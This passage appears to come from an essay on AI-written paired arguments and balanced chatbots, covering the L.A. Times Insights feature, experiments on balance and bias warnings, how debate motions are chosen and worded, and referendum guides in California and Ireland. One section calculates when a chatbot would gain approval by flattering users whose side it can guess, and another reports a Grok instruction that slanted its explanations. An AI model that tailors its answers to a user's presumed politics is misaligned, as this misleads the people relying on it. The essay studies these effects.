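Insights also labelled each piece's political position, though showing paired AI arguments doesn't require this. It labelled Lewis's column "center-left", presumably because the column criticised Trump, even though Lewis calls himself a Reagan Republican.

Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, argued that political labels such as "Center Left" make opinion pieces less persuasive by making it harder for readers to change their minds. A conservative who finds a column convincing and then sees that label learns that agreeing would mean siding with political opponents. Davis similarly worried that the label would reassure readers who already agreed and drive away the few who didn't, who are the people a second viewpoint is supposed to help.

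Neither writer had data on Insights, and there still seems to be none. The Associated Press asked the newspaper's management how readers were responding but got no answer. The feature was still running on opinion pieces in April 2025, and in July 2026 the *L.A. Times Insights* page still described it in the present tense and invited feedback. The Klan episode shows how the tool could fail in public, but not whether it helped or misled the people who used it on ordinary columns.

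### Similar products

TheWrap likened Insights to two features on the social network X, the chatbot Grok and Community Notes. Grok answers questions about posts in one voice, so it is closer to a plain answer than to paired arguments. Community Notes has a filter that Insights lacked. Volunteers, and more recently AI systems, propose notes to go beneath a post, but X displays a note only when people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, and most proposed notes never appear. A note that seemed to excuse the Klan would probably have failed that test, and a post that needed no correction would go without one. Rating takes time, however, and a false post can spread widely before it finishes.

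News apps such as Particle and Ground News summarise how outlets with different politics cover the same story. Because they describe positions already published, they are less likely to invent a dispute, although a summary can still make a fringe position look more widely held than it is. Anyone can also get paired arguments by asking an ordinary chatbot to argue both sides. None of the companies behind these products seems to have published how often people who read one side go on to read the other.

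### How much approval does a balanced answer lose?

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how tempted people would be to abandon a balanced AI tool for one that agrees with them. They took 200 questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, about 20 American political issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Five AI models answered each question in their usual way. One of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer gave a short paragraph from each side and closed with a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

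Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it or how. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval), with 0.5 as neutral.

| Answer by GPT-5.4 | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argued the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
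| Argued the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gave both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Readers rated balanced answers about 0.06 points lower than answers that took their side, equivalent to one reader in four marking the answer one step lower on the five-step questionnaire. When asked whether the answer was fair, they rated balanced answers at most 2% lower. Participants strongly disliked 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones.

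The figures also show when flattery would pay. Averaging the two sides, people gave 0.745 to answers that took their side, 0.475 to answers that took the other side and 0.685 to balanced ones. If a chatbot guesses the reader's side correctly with probability *p* and argues for it, its average approval is

0.745*p* + 0.475(1 − *p*)

This equals 0.685 when *p* is about 78%. A chatbot that knows nothing about its users will therefore please them more by giving both sides. One that remembers months of conversations with a user could probably guess that user's side correctly more than 78% of the time, at least on the main party issues, and would then gain a little approval by taking it.

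Some drops in approval were much larger than the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer than for their own side's answer, and on moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Complaints about false balance were also more common for balanced answers than for the models' usual ones.

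Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether people favoured carbon taxes, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate was changing. Equal approval from both sides is a sensible sign of fairness on a question of values, but on a question of fact it would mean that people who are wrong like the answer as much as people who are right. Those who are wrong might like it because it tells them the truth respectfully, or because it lets them keep their false belief. Stray and colleagues expect that having to satisfy both sides would encourage accuracy, since each side would object to the other's falsehoods, but they haven't tested this.

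### Balance and readers who distrust the mainstream

The people who most need a correction are often the least willing to accept one from an official source. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such people would welcome a chatbot that presented mainstream and alternative perspectives together. Their first study compared 84 people inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general with 93 who weren't. The second compared 23 people who believed conspiracy theories about climate change with 35 who believed them less.

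Both groups responded positively in both studies, and people with stronger conspiracy beliefs responded more positively than the others. Those who trusted the chatbot and found it useful were more likely to say they would use one.

The samples were small, especially in the climate study. With groups of 23 and 35, the margin of error on the difference between them is about half a standard deviation, which is as large as many effects in psychology. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than any estimate of its size. Another limitation is that the comparisons measured how much people trusted and valued the chatbot, and someone who enjoys using it every day could still believe that climate change is a hoax.

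The chatbot probably appealed to people with conspiracy beliefs because it presented their views beside mainstream ones. But on a question that scientists have largely settled, this layout can make experts look divided. A designer could give the alternative view less space or add a notice that nearly all scientists reject it. That would make the page more accurate, but it may lose the readers who came because they felt taken seriously. Leaving the two views as equals keeps those readers but may mislead everyone else.

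People don't seem to need to trust an AI before it can correct them, which makes the dilemma less severe. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, students trusted the disagreeing chatbot less than the balanced one, but it changed more minds. However, those students had already agreed to a conversation. Trust may matter less for whether an argument works than for whether people come back to hear another, and the evidence on balanced chatbots is mainly about whether people come back.

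A compromise is to show the distrusted view in full and then answer it, with the expert count beside both. It would be easy to test whether people with strong conspiracy beliefs would still like that chatbot, and the result would be more useful than knowing that they like one that leaves out the answer.

### When people hear that the AI is biased

Any successful tool for correcting political beliefs will attract accusations of bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured how much those accusations reduce a chatbot's ability to persuade. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one of six points, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves or whether rent control brings the benefits its supporters expect. Each participant had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT tried to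 persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful.

Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version added information about the possible politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It also showed Democrats a photograph of him with Donald Trump, and Republicans one of him with Nancy Pelosi. Other participants read about bias in no particular direction, or read nothing.

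| Before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken view (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 |
| Warning of bias towards the other party | 0.93 |
| Same warning with Altman's politics and photograph | 0.86 |

The stronger warning cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of participants who dropped the mistaken view altogether fell by a larger proportion, from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the stronger one. Warnings of bias against the participant's own party reduced persuasion significantly more than the notice about bias in general.

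Participants who saw the stronger warning stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing harder than the control group. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, which matters for any tool that depends on repeat visits. The warnings seemed to work on Democrats and Republicans alike.

Disclosing the AI's persuasive aim had no detectable effect in *Just the Facts*, but a 28% loss would have been only about three points, which that experiment could easily have missed. People may also object less to an AI meant to persuade them than to one that works for their opponents.

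The AI kept 72% of its persuasive effect even after the stronger warning. That is a large share, but participants heard the accusation only once, from researchers they had no particular reason to trust, whereas politicians and commentators can repeat it for years.

Paired arguments should be harder to attack in this way, because each reader can see a case for their own side. Stray and colleagues found nearly equal approval scores for balanced answers, which supports this. But if one company's model writes both cases, a suspicious reader can claim that it made one weaker on purpose, and sometimes one case will in fact be weak. No published experiment seems to have combined paired arguments with a warning about bias.

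DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they were told it leaned towards the other party. The political labels on Insights resemble a mild version of that warning, because a newspaper that labels a column "Center Left" tells its conservative readers something similar about the columnist. The experiment didn't test labels on articles, but it makes Benton's objection more plausible.

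### Who would press the button?

Insights appeared only when a reader asked for it. Arellano thought this made the whole dispute less important, because readers could ignore the button just as they ignore the comments section. But this is the main problem for a tool meant to correct false beliefs, since it can't help readers who never open it.

Suppose that 10,000 people open an article about cloth masks, 2% press a button to see paired arguments, and half of those, or 100 people, read both cases. These percentages are invented, and the real ones could be higher. If the arguments raise accuracy by 7 percentage points, as the COVID-19 debates did, seven more readers end up with the right answer. A correct sentence in the article would do better if it changed the minds of just eight of the 10,000.

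The people who press the button also won't be a random sample. The most eager may be those who disagreed with the column from the start and want to see their own view in print. They would get an argument they already agree with, while readers who agreed with the columnist would leave without seeing it. An undecided reader might press the button too, and could gain more from the arguments than the average participant in an experiment. So the effect on each reader might be larger or smaller than in the laboratory, but far fewer people would see the arguments.

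Paired arguments may work better in a chatbot than in a newspaper column. Someone who asks whether cloth masks work as well as surgical ones already wants to know, and two cases would at least address their question. But they would have to read more to get an answer that could have fit in one line. Stray and colleagues' participants sometimes praised balanced answers for being short, but those answers had only a paragraph for each side, and a three-round debate would take much more reading.

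Developers could show both cases to everyone, which would reach the readers who would never press a button to see them, including many who hold the false belief. But when most readers already judge a claim correctly, this could mislead more people than it corrects.

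## Which claims should be put up for debate, and in what words?

A claim is suitable for public debate when informed people still disagree about it for good reasons. If experts have an answer, a website should usually give and explain that answer, even when much of the public disagrees. The wording needs as much care as the choice of claim, because a small change to the motion can change which evidence matters and which side is likely to win.

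Readers who come across a debate on whether vaccines cause autism will assume that somebody had a reason to think the question was open. *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) describes a similar inference in conversation. People who hear a leading question assume that the questioner had some basis for asking it, so they treat the question as evidence for whatever it implies. Staying neutral about the verdict doesn't prevent this, since readers see the motion before either case.

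### Three tests

Teachers have to make the same choice. In nondirective teaching, they present an issue without taking a position, much as paired arguments do. In directive teaching, they lead students to a particular answer, as a corrective dialogue does. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) reviews a long argument among philosophers of education about which issues should be taught which way.

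In 1981, Robert Dearden proposed an epistemic test, under which teachers should treat an issue as controversial when "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason". Michael Hand defended this test in 2008. He argued that education should make people more rational, so teachers should encourage students to accept a claim if, and only if, the evidence for it is good enough. Presenting a well-established claim as open would work against that aim.

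The test rules out debates on claims with an agreed answer, which are the claims where paired arguments could clearly correct someone. If it is applied strictly, paired arguments can correct little except overconfidence.

Someone also has to decide what is reasonable. Anders and Shudak would call an issue controversial when the authorities in the relevant fields can't agree. This is easier to check, but people can then dispute who counts as an authority. Tillson supports Hand's test, but in *When to Teach for Belief* (2017) he rejects two of Hand's main arguments and defends the test only for "momentous propositions". Some liberal philosophers would restrict it further, to what politically reasonable citizens could accept. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023), Tillson replies that this restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself. Hand answers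 another group of critics in *Revisited* (2026).

A political test, which philosophers of education call the behavioural criterion, would put a claim up for debate whenever the public disagrees about it. This has some democratic appeal, since the website doesn't have to rule on who is right. But Dearden pointed out that children disagree about the capitals of countries, and he feared that the test would teach people to confuse what is true with what some group thinks is true. Hand noted that many open questions cause little dispute because they are remote from people's concerns, and that many public disputes are about questions with well-established answers. Whether the Holocaust happened is not an open question, even though some people deny it. The test would also let anyone who can create public disagreement about a claim get it put up for debate.

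The third option is a behavioural test, which selects a claim if many people hold a false belief about it and would keep that belief if nobody raised the subject. This test comes closest to the proposal's purpose, but it shows only that people need correcting, and a debate may be a poor way to correct them. If more than about three quarters of readers are already right, a debate may mislead more people than it corrects.

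*Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2023) found that surveys generally fail to identify firmly held false beliefs. Even people who said they were 100% certain of falsehoods about climate change, vaccine side effects or COVID-19 deaths often changed their answers over time. Many of them may have been guessing, and a debate would give those people a proper argument for a false belief they barely held.

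It seems best to use the epistemic test to decide whether to hold a debate, and the behavioural test to decide which claims to address first. Public disagreement about a claim is a good reason to publish something about it, but not to present the claim as an open question.

### Real reversals and manufactured controversies

People who want more claims debated point out that experts have been wrong before. For much of the 20th century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s, the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients and proposed that they caused the ulcers. Many specialists dismissed the idea. Trials then showed that killing the bacteria usually stopped ulcers from coming back, and in 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics. Telling patients in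 1985 that the cause of ulcers was settled would have misinformed them.

Refusing to debate can also look like fear of losing. Antle (2007), in *Standing the Heat*, asked why people who thought the evidence on global warming was overwhelming were telling dissenters to shut up instead of refuting them. A reader who already distrusts scientists may well ask the same question.

But examples like the ulcer story are easy to remember partly because the dissenters won. In a debate that Antle describes, the oceanographer Richard Somerville said, "Most people who think they're a Galileo are just wrong." Some supposed reversals of consensus also never happened. When an opponent cited a 1970s *Newsweek* story about global cooling, Somerville objected that it was media hype, not a scientific consensus.

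The other side of the dispute worries about people who create disagreement on purpose. Ceccarelli (2010), in *Controversy Over Uncertainty*, describes manufactured controversies, in which someone invents a scientific dispute for the public although scientists disagree little or not at all. The aim is usually political, such as delaying a regulation or getting schools to teach an alternative to evolution.

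The best-documented case is the tobacco industry. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies set up a research committee in 1954 with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill had convinced them that supporting science would work better than shunning it. They planned to amplify sceptics of the link between smoking and disease, partly by funding research. Ceccarelli quotes a 1969 industry memo that called doubt "our product" and "the means of establishing a controversy".

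Internal documents later showed that the tobacco companies had known smoking was dangerous, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved three of the industry's research bodies, and a 2006 court ruling barred US tobacco companies from recreating them. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* describes the industry's campaign as a model that others copied. Under the political test, the industry would have received equal space because it had succeeded in spreading doubt, and it could have used that space to spread more.

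Ceccarelli explains why scientists find such campaigns hard to answer. If they refuse to debate, they seem dogmatic, and if they agree, the public may think there are two equally strong sides. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt faced this choice in March 2007, before a New York debate on the motion "Global Warming Is Not a Crisis". In his blog post *Global Warming debate* (2007), published two days before the event, he wondered whether taking part would help perpetuate the idea that warming itself was still in question.

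Schmidt argued against the motion, and his side lost. Support for the motion rose from about 30% of the audience to 46%, while opposition fell from 57% to 42%. Writing afterwards on RealClimate (2007), Schmidt admitted that his team had been dull. He also said such debates were probably not worthwhile, whatever the result, because there was too little time to examine any point seriously and one side could make more spurious points than the other could rebut.

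Honest dissent can be hard to tell from manufactured controversy while the argument is still going on. The tobacco documents came out decades after the campaign began. The two can also overlap. In the late 1950s, the eminent statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, argued that a genetic tendency might explain both smoking and lung cancer. Whether dissenters produce evidence that changes specialists' minds is a better clue than their motives. Warren and Marshall did produce such evidence, although it took about ten years.

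When a factual question is settled, the concern about manufactured controversy seems stronger than the case made by critics of consensus, because a website can discuss the question without holding a debate. A direct answer can state the dissenters' best argument and explain what is wrong with it, much as corrective dialogues have done in changing the minds of many conspiracy believers. When specialists are starting to change their minds, the critics have the better case, and a website should say that the question is open.

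### One subject, four motions

Suppose a website decides to hold a debate about nuclear power. The table gives four possible motions, with a prediction of who would win each.

| Motion | Evidence that matters | Burden of proof | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power is safe | Accidents, radiation and waste | The case for must rule out serious danger | Against |
| Nuclear power is safer than coal | Deaths and illness for the same amount of electricity | Equal, since both sides must compare the two | For |
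| Nuclear power is worth its cost | Building costs, reliability and the price of alternatives | The case for must show that the benefits are larger | Whichever side has the better example |
| Countries should expand nuclear power | All of the above, plus people's priorities | The case for must justify a change | Depends on readers' values |

The first motion doesn't say how safe is safe enough, so the side arguing against it can win by describing Chernobyl. In the second, Chernobyl's deaths are only part of the total. By standard estimates, coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution. A reader could finish the first debate frightened of nuclear power and the second reassured, though neither contained a false statement. A reactor builder would prefer the second motion and an anti-nuclear campaign would prefer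 the first, and both could say they had given each side equal space.

The third motion doesn't specify which reactors it covers. Keeping an old reactor running is often fairly cheap, while the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than twice their original estimate. The fourth has no correct answer, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how to weigh a small risk of a terrible accident against lower emissions.

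### How much difference does wording make?

Survey researchers have measured wording effects by asking similar groups different versions of a question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* (2021) reports that in 2005, 51% of American respondents supported a law letting doctors give dying patients "the means to end their lives". Only 44% did when the question described the same practice as helping patients "in committing suicide".

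A larger gap appeared in January 2003, when 68% favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question included the possibility of thousands of casualties among US forces. Some of that 25-point gap reflects a difference in substance, because supporting military action in the longer version meant accepting possible casualties that the shorter one left out. Debate motions can also differ in substance, as "safe" and "safer than coal" do, or only in wording, as "nuclear power" and "atomic power" do.

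These figures come from people answering a question without reading any arguments. A debate might shrink the effect, because the other side can mention the casualties. It might also enlarge the effect, because the motion determines what each side has to prove. The COVID-19 debates improved accuracy by 7 percentage points, the same as the difference between the two descriptions of assisted dying.

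One improvement is to state both positions in the motion. The UK's Electoral Commission (2015) tested a proposed referendum question, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" Voters understood it, but some people thought it favoured staying, because it named only that option and "yes" meant keeping things as they were. The Commission didn't consider the question significantly leading, but it recommended naming both options, partly because Leave campaigners might otherwise question the legitimacy of the result.

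Pew Research Center also recommends asking people to choose between two statements, because some tend to agree with whatever statement they see. A website could ask readers whether coal or nuclear power causes more deaths per unit of electricity, rather than ask them to mark one statement true or false. It could also show half its readers one wording and half another, as Pew Research Center does. If the winner changes with the wording, the website should report that instead of a single verdict.

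### Motions that need rewriting

Stating two positions can create a false dichotomy, in which the right answer is both or neither. A debate in 1990 on whether stress or bacteria caused ulcers would have left out painkillers such as aspirin, which also cause them. The choice of alternative can also change which position people favor. In a Pew Research Center poll from January 2002, 52% said it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When the alternative was "the war on terrorism", one part of foreign policy, 52% chose that and 33% chose domestic policy.

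Other motions mix facts with values. In the 2007 climate debate, both teams mostly accepted that people were warming the planet. They disagreed about how bad the effects would be and whether poverty deserved attention first. Somerville took "crisis" to mean a decisive turning point, while the novelist Michael Crichton argued that the world had more urgent problems. Revkin (2007), in *Global Meltdown*, noted that the teams' agreement about the cause of warming was largely obscured by their arguing. The audience's vote can't show which of these questions changed people's minds, yet Antle called the result a shift against "the global warming conventional wisdom".

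The motion could have been split into three: that people are causing most of the warming, that the warming will do great harm this century, and that governments should spend more on fighting it than on fighting poverty. A website could answer the first directly, debate particular estimates for the second, and treat the third as a question of values. The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) observes that the moral and social implications of using science are often more contentious than the findings. Separating the three motions would stop readers from rejecting a fact because they dislike a policy.

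Sometimes the answer depends on the conditions, as it does when comparing cloth and surgical masks. The motion could then state those conditions, for example by specifying a single-layer cotton mask and a surgical mask that both fit well. This makes the motion less interesting but possible to answer. If readers mainly need to know which conditions matter, a short list would help them more than two opposing arguments.

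### Sorting five claims

An editor could begin by separating factual claims from value judgments. For each factual claim, the editor would check whether informed people reasonably disagree, how many readers are likely to be wrong, and whether a debate would help them more than a direct answer. The first two rows below use the survey of economists from Koehler's experiment on false balance.

| Claim | What experts think | Decision |
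|---|---|---|
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% agreed, 27% were uncertain, 36% disagreed | Debate |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% agreed, 10% were uncertain, 4% disagreed | Debate with a weight-of-evidence statement |
| The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism | Large studies have found no link | Correct directly |
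| Doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients end their lives | Expertise can't settle it | Treat as a value question |
| Finland does not exist | Nobody seriously disputes that it does | Leave alone |

The minimum-wage claim suits a debate because economists are divided on it. The motion should specify the size of the increase, since a small rise and a doubling could have very different effects. Although the website can't show which readers were right, it can correct anyone who thinks the answer is obvious.

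The claim about taxis is the hardest to assign to either a debate or a direct answer. A direct answer would probably leave more readers with the majority view. But many people who have paid triple for a ride home probably disagree with the economists, so a debate could correct more false beliefs and might unsettle fewer correct ones. It is also reasonable to ask which consumers benefit, since higher fares bring out more drivers but price some passengers out. The weight-of-evidence statement should give the exact survey figures. If testing showed that readers still thought economists were evenly split after reading the debate, the editor should replace it with a direct answer.

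The vaccine claim passes the political and behavioural tests, because people disagree about it and many of them are wrong, but it fails the epistemic test. A good correction would address the reasons parents give, for example by explaining that signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children get this vaccine, which makes a coincidence look like a cause.

The website can present both sides of the debate over assisted dying without scoring anyone's answer. It should treat factual questions separately, such as what has happened where the practice is legal. A count of how many doctors approve would reflect doctors' values, not the right answer. Some questions of value, such as whether slavery was acceptable, don't deserve two equal cases because one side has no reasonable argument.

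The claim about Finland began as an internet joke. A few people might mark it true in a survey, but most of them would probably be joking or not paying attention. A debate would spread the claim to people who had never heard it, and a one-sentence answer is enough for anyone who asks.

These decisions can go out of date. In 1983, an editor might reasonably have ignored the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. By 1990, it would have deserved a debate with a note that most specialists disagreed, and after 1994 the website could have told readers, without a debate, that bacteria cause most ulcers. Each decision should therefore carry a date and a short list of the evidence that would change it.

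## Who should choose the questions and write the rules?

The organisation that picks the claims for a public debate tool probably shouldn't also own the AI that argues about them. Governments and broadcasters have shown the public two sides of issues for decades, dividing the work in very different ways. Current rules on AI neutrality barely cover the choice of claims.

Whoever chooses the questions can steer opinion even if every argument is fair. Suppose an oil company runs a debate website and lists only climate claims that scientists accept and most readers already believe. Debates on such claims may mislead more people than they correct, so after a year readers could be less sure of climate science, although a reviewer who checked each argument would find nothing wrong.

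Other rules can have the same effect. A seemingly rigorous rule that both sides may cite only randomised trials would badly weaken the case that smoking causes lung cancer, because nobody can randomly assign people to smoke for 30 years. The operator could also give its preferred side the better model, or always show that side first.

### One line in Grok's instructions

A single sentence in a model's instructions can bias its output on a subject the sentence doesn't mention. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the social network X, where users can press an "Explain this post" button to have the chatbot Grok add context to a post. X's owner had published the instructions Grok receives, including four guidelines for a good answer, so the researchers could reproduce the feature.

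They had Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, five times each. Every explanation contained three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170, and another AI model classified each claim's position. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims backed it and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, most of the claims backed it and 4% opposed it. Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a post opposing abortion rights than one supporting them (95% interval 9 to 38).

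The researchers then removed the guidelines one at a time. The third guideline was "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". "Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who disapproves. Including this guideline widened the gap by 20 points, and without it the bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

Whoever wrote the guideline may not have been thinking about abortion. A debate website could easily adopt a similar one, since "challenge the mainstream view" sounds like good advice for a debater. The website's editors probably wouldn't spot the problem by reading their instructions. They would have to compare what the model wrote with and without each instruction.

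The study has limits. The posts dated from 2016 and covered one subject, and the researchers didn't measure whether Grok's context changed anyone's mind. They did use a mathematical model to estimate what could happen if AI slightly slanted the posts that people read. In the model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the views they see from others. Call the weight on the original view *λ*, and let *m* be the share of an author's opinion that survives the AI's editing. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is balanced, the final shift in average opinion equals the AI's first nudge multiplied by

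(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

With *λ* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9. A one-point nudge becomes a shift of nearly two points because people pass on opinions that the AI has already moved, and the AI then moves them again. In simulations on real social networks, the shift was up to 8.9 times the first nudge. Readers of a debate website would amplify its slant this way only if they repeated what they read and the same AI kept editing it, and nobody has measured whether this happens.

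### Six candidates

| Who chooses | Expertise | Independence | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Know the models better than the subjects | Weak on AI regulation and their owners' interests | To customers and shareholders | Minutes |
| News publishers | Good at spotting live disputes | Depends on the owner | To readers, who can leave | Hours |
| Governments | Can call on official experts | Weak on their own record | To voters and courts | Weeks or months |
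| Expert bodies | Strong on facts, no special authority on values | Depends on funding | Mostly to other experts | Months |
| Randomly selected citizens | Need time to learn | Strong, though organisers choose what they read | Little once they go home | Weeks |
| Users | Varies widely | Organised groups can flood the system | None | Minutes |

AI companies are the default choice because they already have the models and the audience, and already make many of the relevant decisions. For example, Ghosh and colleagues point out that a developer can set a chatbot's intended character in one centrally written document. If the same company also chose the questions, one management team would control both the questions and the answers on each side. News publishers have more practice at choosing subjects, but the *Los Angeles Times* launched its AI counter-arguments when its owner was openly dissatisfied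 with the paper's opinion pages.

If users choose the questions, for example by typing one into a chatbot and asking for both sides, nobody else sets the agenda. But people seldom ask for a debate about something they feel sure of, so this would miss many of the false beliefs that the proposal is meant to correct. Users may also word the question in a way that favours their own side.

These strengths suit different parts of the job. Users can nominate claims, which shows what people are wondering about. An expert body can judge whether informed people still disagree about each one. A panel of randomly selected citizens can then decide which of the remaining claims matter most and whether the wording seems fair to both sides. The panel shouldn't decide whether a factual question is still open, because 20 sensible people can easily be wrong about a technical subject such as vaccines.

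### California's voter guide

California has a long-running system of paired arguments that no single office fully controls. Before a statewide vote on ballot measures, the state mails every voting household a guide with the arguments. The office that publishes the guide doesn't choose the questions. Of the 14 measures in November 2026, the legislature put five on the ballot and the other nine qualified by petition, which took 546,651 valid signatures for an ordinary law and 874,641 for a constitutional amendment (California Secretary of State, 2026).

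It doesn't write the cases either; supporters and opponents submit them. If several groups want to argue the same side, *section 9067* of the California Elections Code gives priority first to the legislators who proposed the measure or the sponsors of the petition, then to genuine citizens' associations, and then to individual voters. Each side sees the other's argument and can answer it in up to 250 words. *Section 9086* (2021) fixes the layout, with the case for a measure on the left-hand page, the case against on the right, and the rebuttals underneath. The fixed order may slightly favour one side, but officials can't change it to suit a particular measure.

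Each page of arguments in the guide carries a notice that they "have not been checked for accuracy by any official agency". The California Secretary of State's *About Ballot Arguments* explains that the office can't verify the text, or change it without a court order. This keeps officials from favouring one side, but it leaves voters to catch any falsehoods. A columnist for NBC Los Angeles called the guide the best in the country but said its arguments were "useless and misleading at times", because campaigns fill them with loaded words tested in polls.

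Voters can judge an argument partly by who signed it. In 2026, the California Secretary of State printed a case for Proposition 40, a one-time tax on billionaires. One of the people who signed it was the chief of staff of a health workers' union. The tax would mostly fund health care, so voters could take that interest into account. An AI-written case has no author with a job or reputation at stake, which removes one source of bias but also a clue that readers use.

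The guide also doesn't supply an argument when nobody submits one. For Proposition 1, an $11.25 billion housing bond, the California Secretary of State's *Quick Reference Guide* notes that nobody submitted an argument against. An AI could have written one in seconds. Voters would then have had an objection to consider, but they would not have known that no group had come forward to make it.

Many Californians look at the guide. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 voters online before the November 2024 election. Of the 89% who said they had received the guide, 54% said they usually or always read it, and 29% said they read only a few pages. The researchers gave half the participants a web version of the guide and the other half a chatbot that used the same text to answer questions.

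The chatbot group scored 18% better on detailed questions about a measure and was about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, without either tool, the two groups scored the same. The experiment tested how well people understood the measures, not whether they could tell which side's claims were true. But it shows a role for AI that gives the developer less power, helping people find their way through arguments that others have written. The developer would still influence which parts of those arguments each reader saw.

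### Why Ireland stopped

Ireland gave a neutral state body the job of writing both cases in referendums, then took the job away after three years. In 1995, the politician Patricia McKenna won a Supreme Court case over the government's use of public money to campaign for legal divorce. The court ruled that the government couldn't spend public funds on only one side of a referendum. The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, then passed the *Referendum Act, 1998*, which required a new Referendum Commission to set out the arguments for and against each proposal in a way "fair to all interests concerned". Parliament chose the question, and the Commission wrote both cases after inviting submissions from the public. A senior judge led the Commission, and its other four members were the state auditor, the ombudsman and the clerks of the two houses.

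Critics soon complained about false balance. In the 1998 vote on the Northern Ireland peace agreement, which about 94% of voters in the Republic approved, the Commission gave equal weight to arguments from very small groups. It replied that it couldn't know the result in advance and that ignoring fringe views would be undemocratic. This is a good defence for a vote, where every citizen's preference counts, but not for a website about vaccines.

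Then, in June 2001, voters rejected the European Union's Nice Treaty on a turnout of about 35%. Sinnott (2002), in *Attitudes and behaviour of the Irish electorate in the first referendum*, analysed a survey of 1,245 adults taken that summer. Only 30% had found the Commission's material valuable, about the same as for the Yes campaign's leaflets (28%) and the No campaign's (31%). Sinnott considered this a worse result for the Commission, since its material covered both sides and should have appealed to more people. More respondents (43%) had found conversations with family, friends and colleagues valuable.

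The Commission's work also had no statistically significant effect on whether people voted, whereas feeling that they didn't understand the issues multiplied people's odds of choosing not to vote by about five. But the survey is weak evidence against paired arguments in general, because the treaty was complicated and the Commission had to rush. The Irish Times, in *Referendum body 'got too little time'*, reported the Commission's complaint that the government had fixed the date only a month before the vote.

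In its *Sixth Progress Report* (November 2001), the All-Party Oireachtas Committee on the Constitution recommended ending the Commission's duty to present both cases. The committee thought that even-handed lists led to "leaden rather than lively presentation". It also argued that voters couldn't tell how much weight each point deserved once the Commission had separated it from the people making it. The committee wanted parties and campaign groups to argue for themselves, with public money divided equally between the two sides.

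The government adopted only half of this plan. The Oireachtas removed the duty that December in the *Referendum Act, 2001*, but the Cabinet decided against funding the campaigns, according to Hennessy's *With hands tied, so little time to 'foster and promote'*. An opinion article in the magazine Village says the government removed the duty because it thought the lists had helped the No side and wanted a different result when it held the vote again. The article also says the government pushed the change through both houses in a day. The committee's report shows there were other reasons for the change, but the timing did nothing to dispel the suspicion. Voters approved the treaty in October 2002, but the second campaign was much livelier, so the result can't show whether the lists had made any difference.

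McKenna, in *Referendum Commission's original role should be restored*, argues that presenting the two cases together exposes contradictions and makes factual errors easier to correct. The public may not have noticed that the Referendum Commission no longer published lists of both sides' arguments. In its *Report on the Referendum on the Lisbon Treaty 2008*, the Commission complained that many people still thought this was its job, seven years after it had lost that role. Readers of a debate website could be just as wrong about who had checked the arguments they were reading.

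### Balance on the airwaves

From 1949 to 1987, American radio and television stations had to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard, though not necessarily equal time. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed the stations, called this the Fairness Doctrine. Stations chose the issues and usually the speakers, and the FCC stepped in mainly when someone complained.

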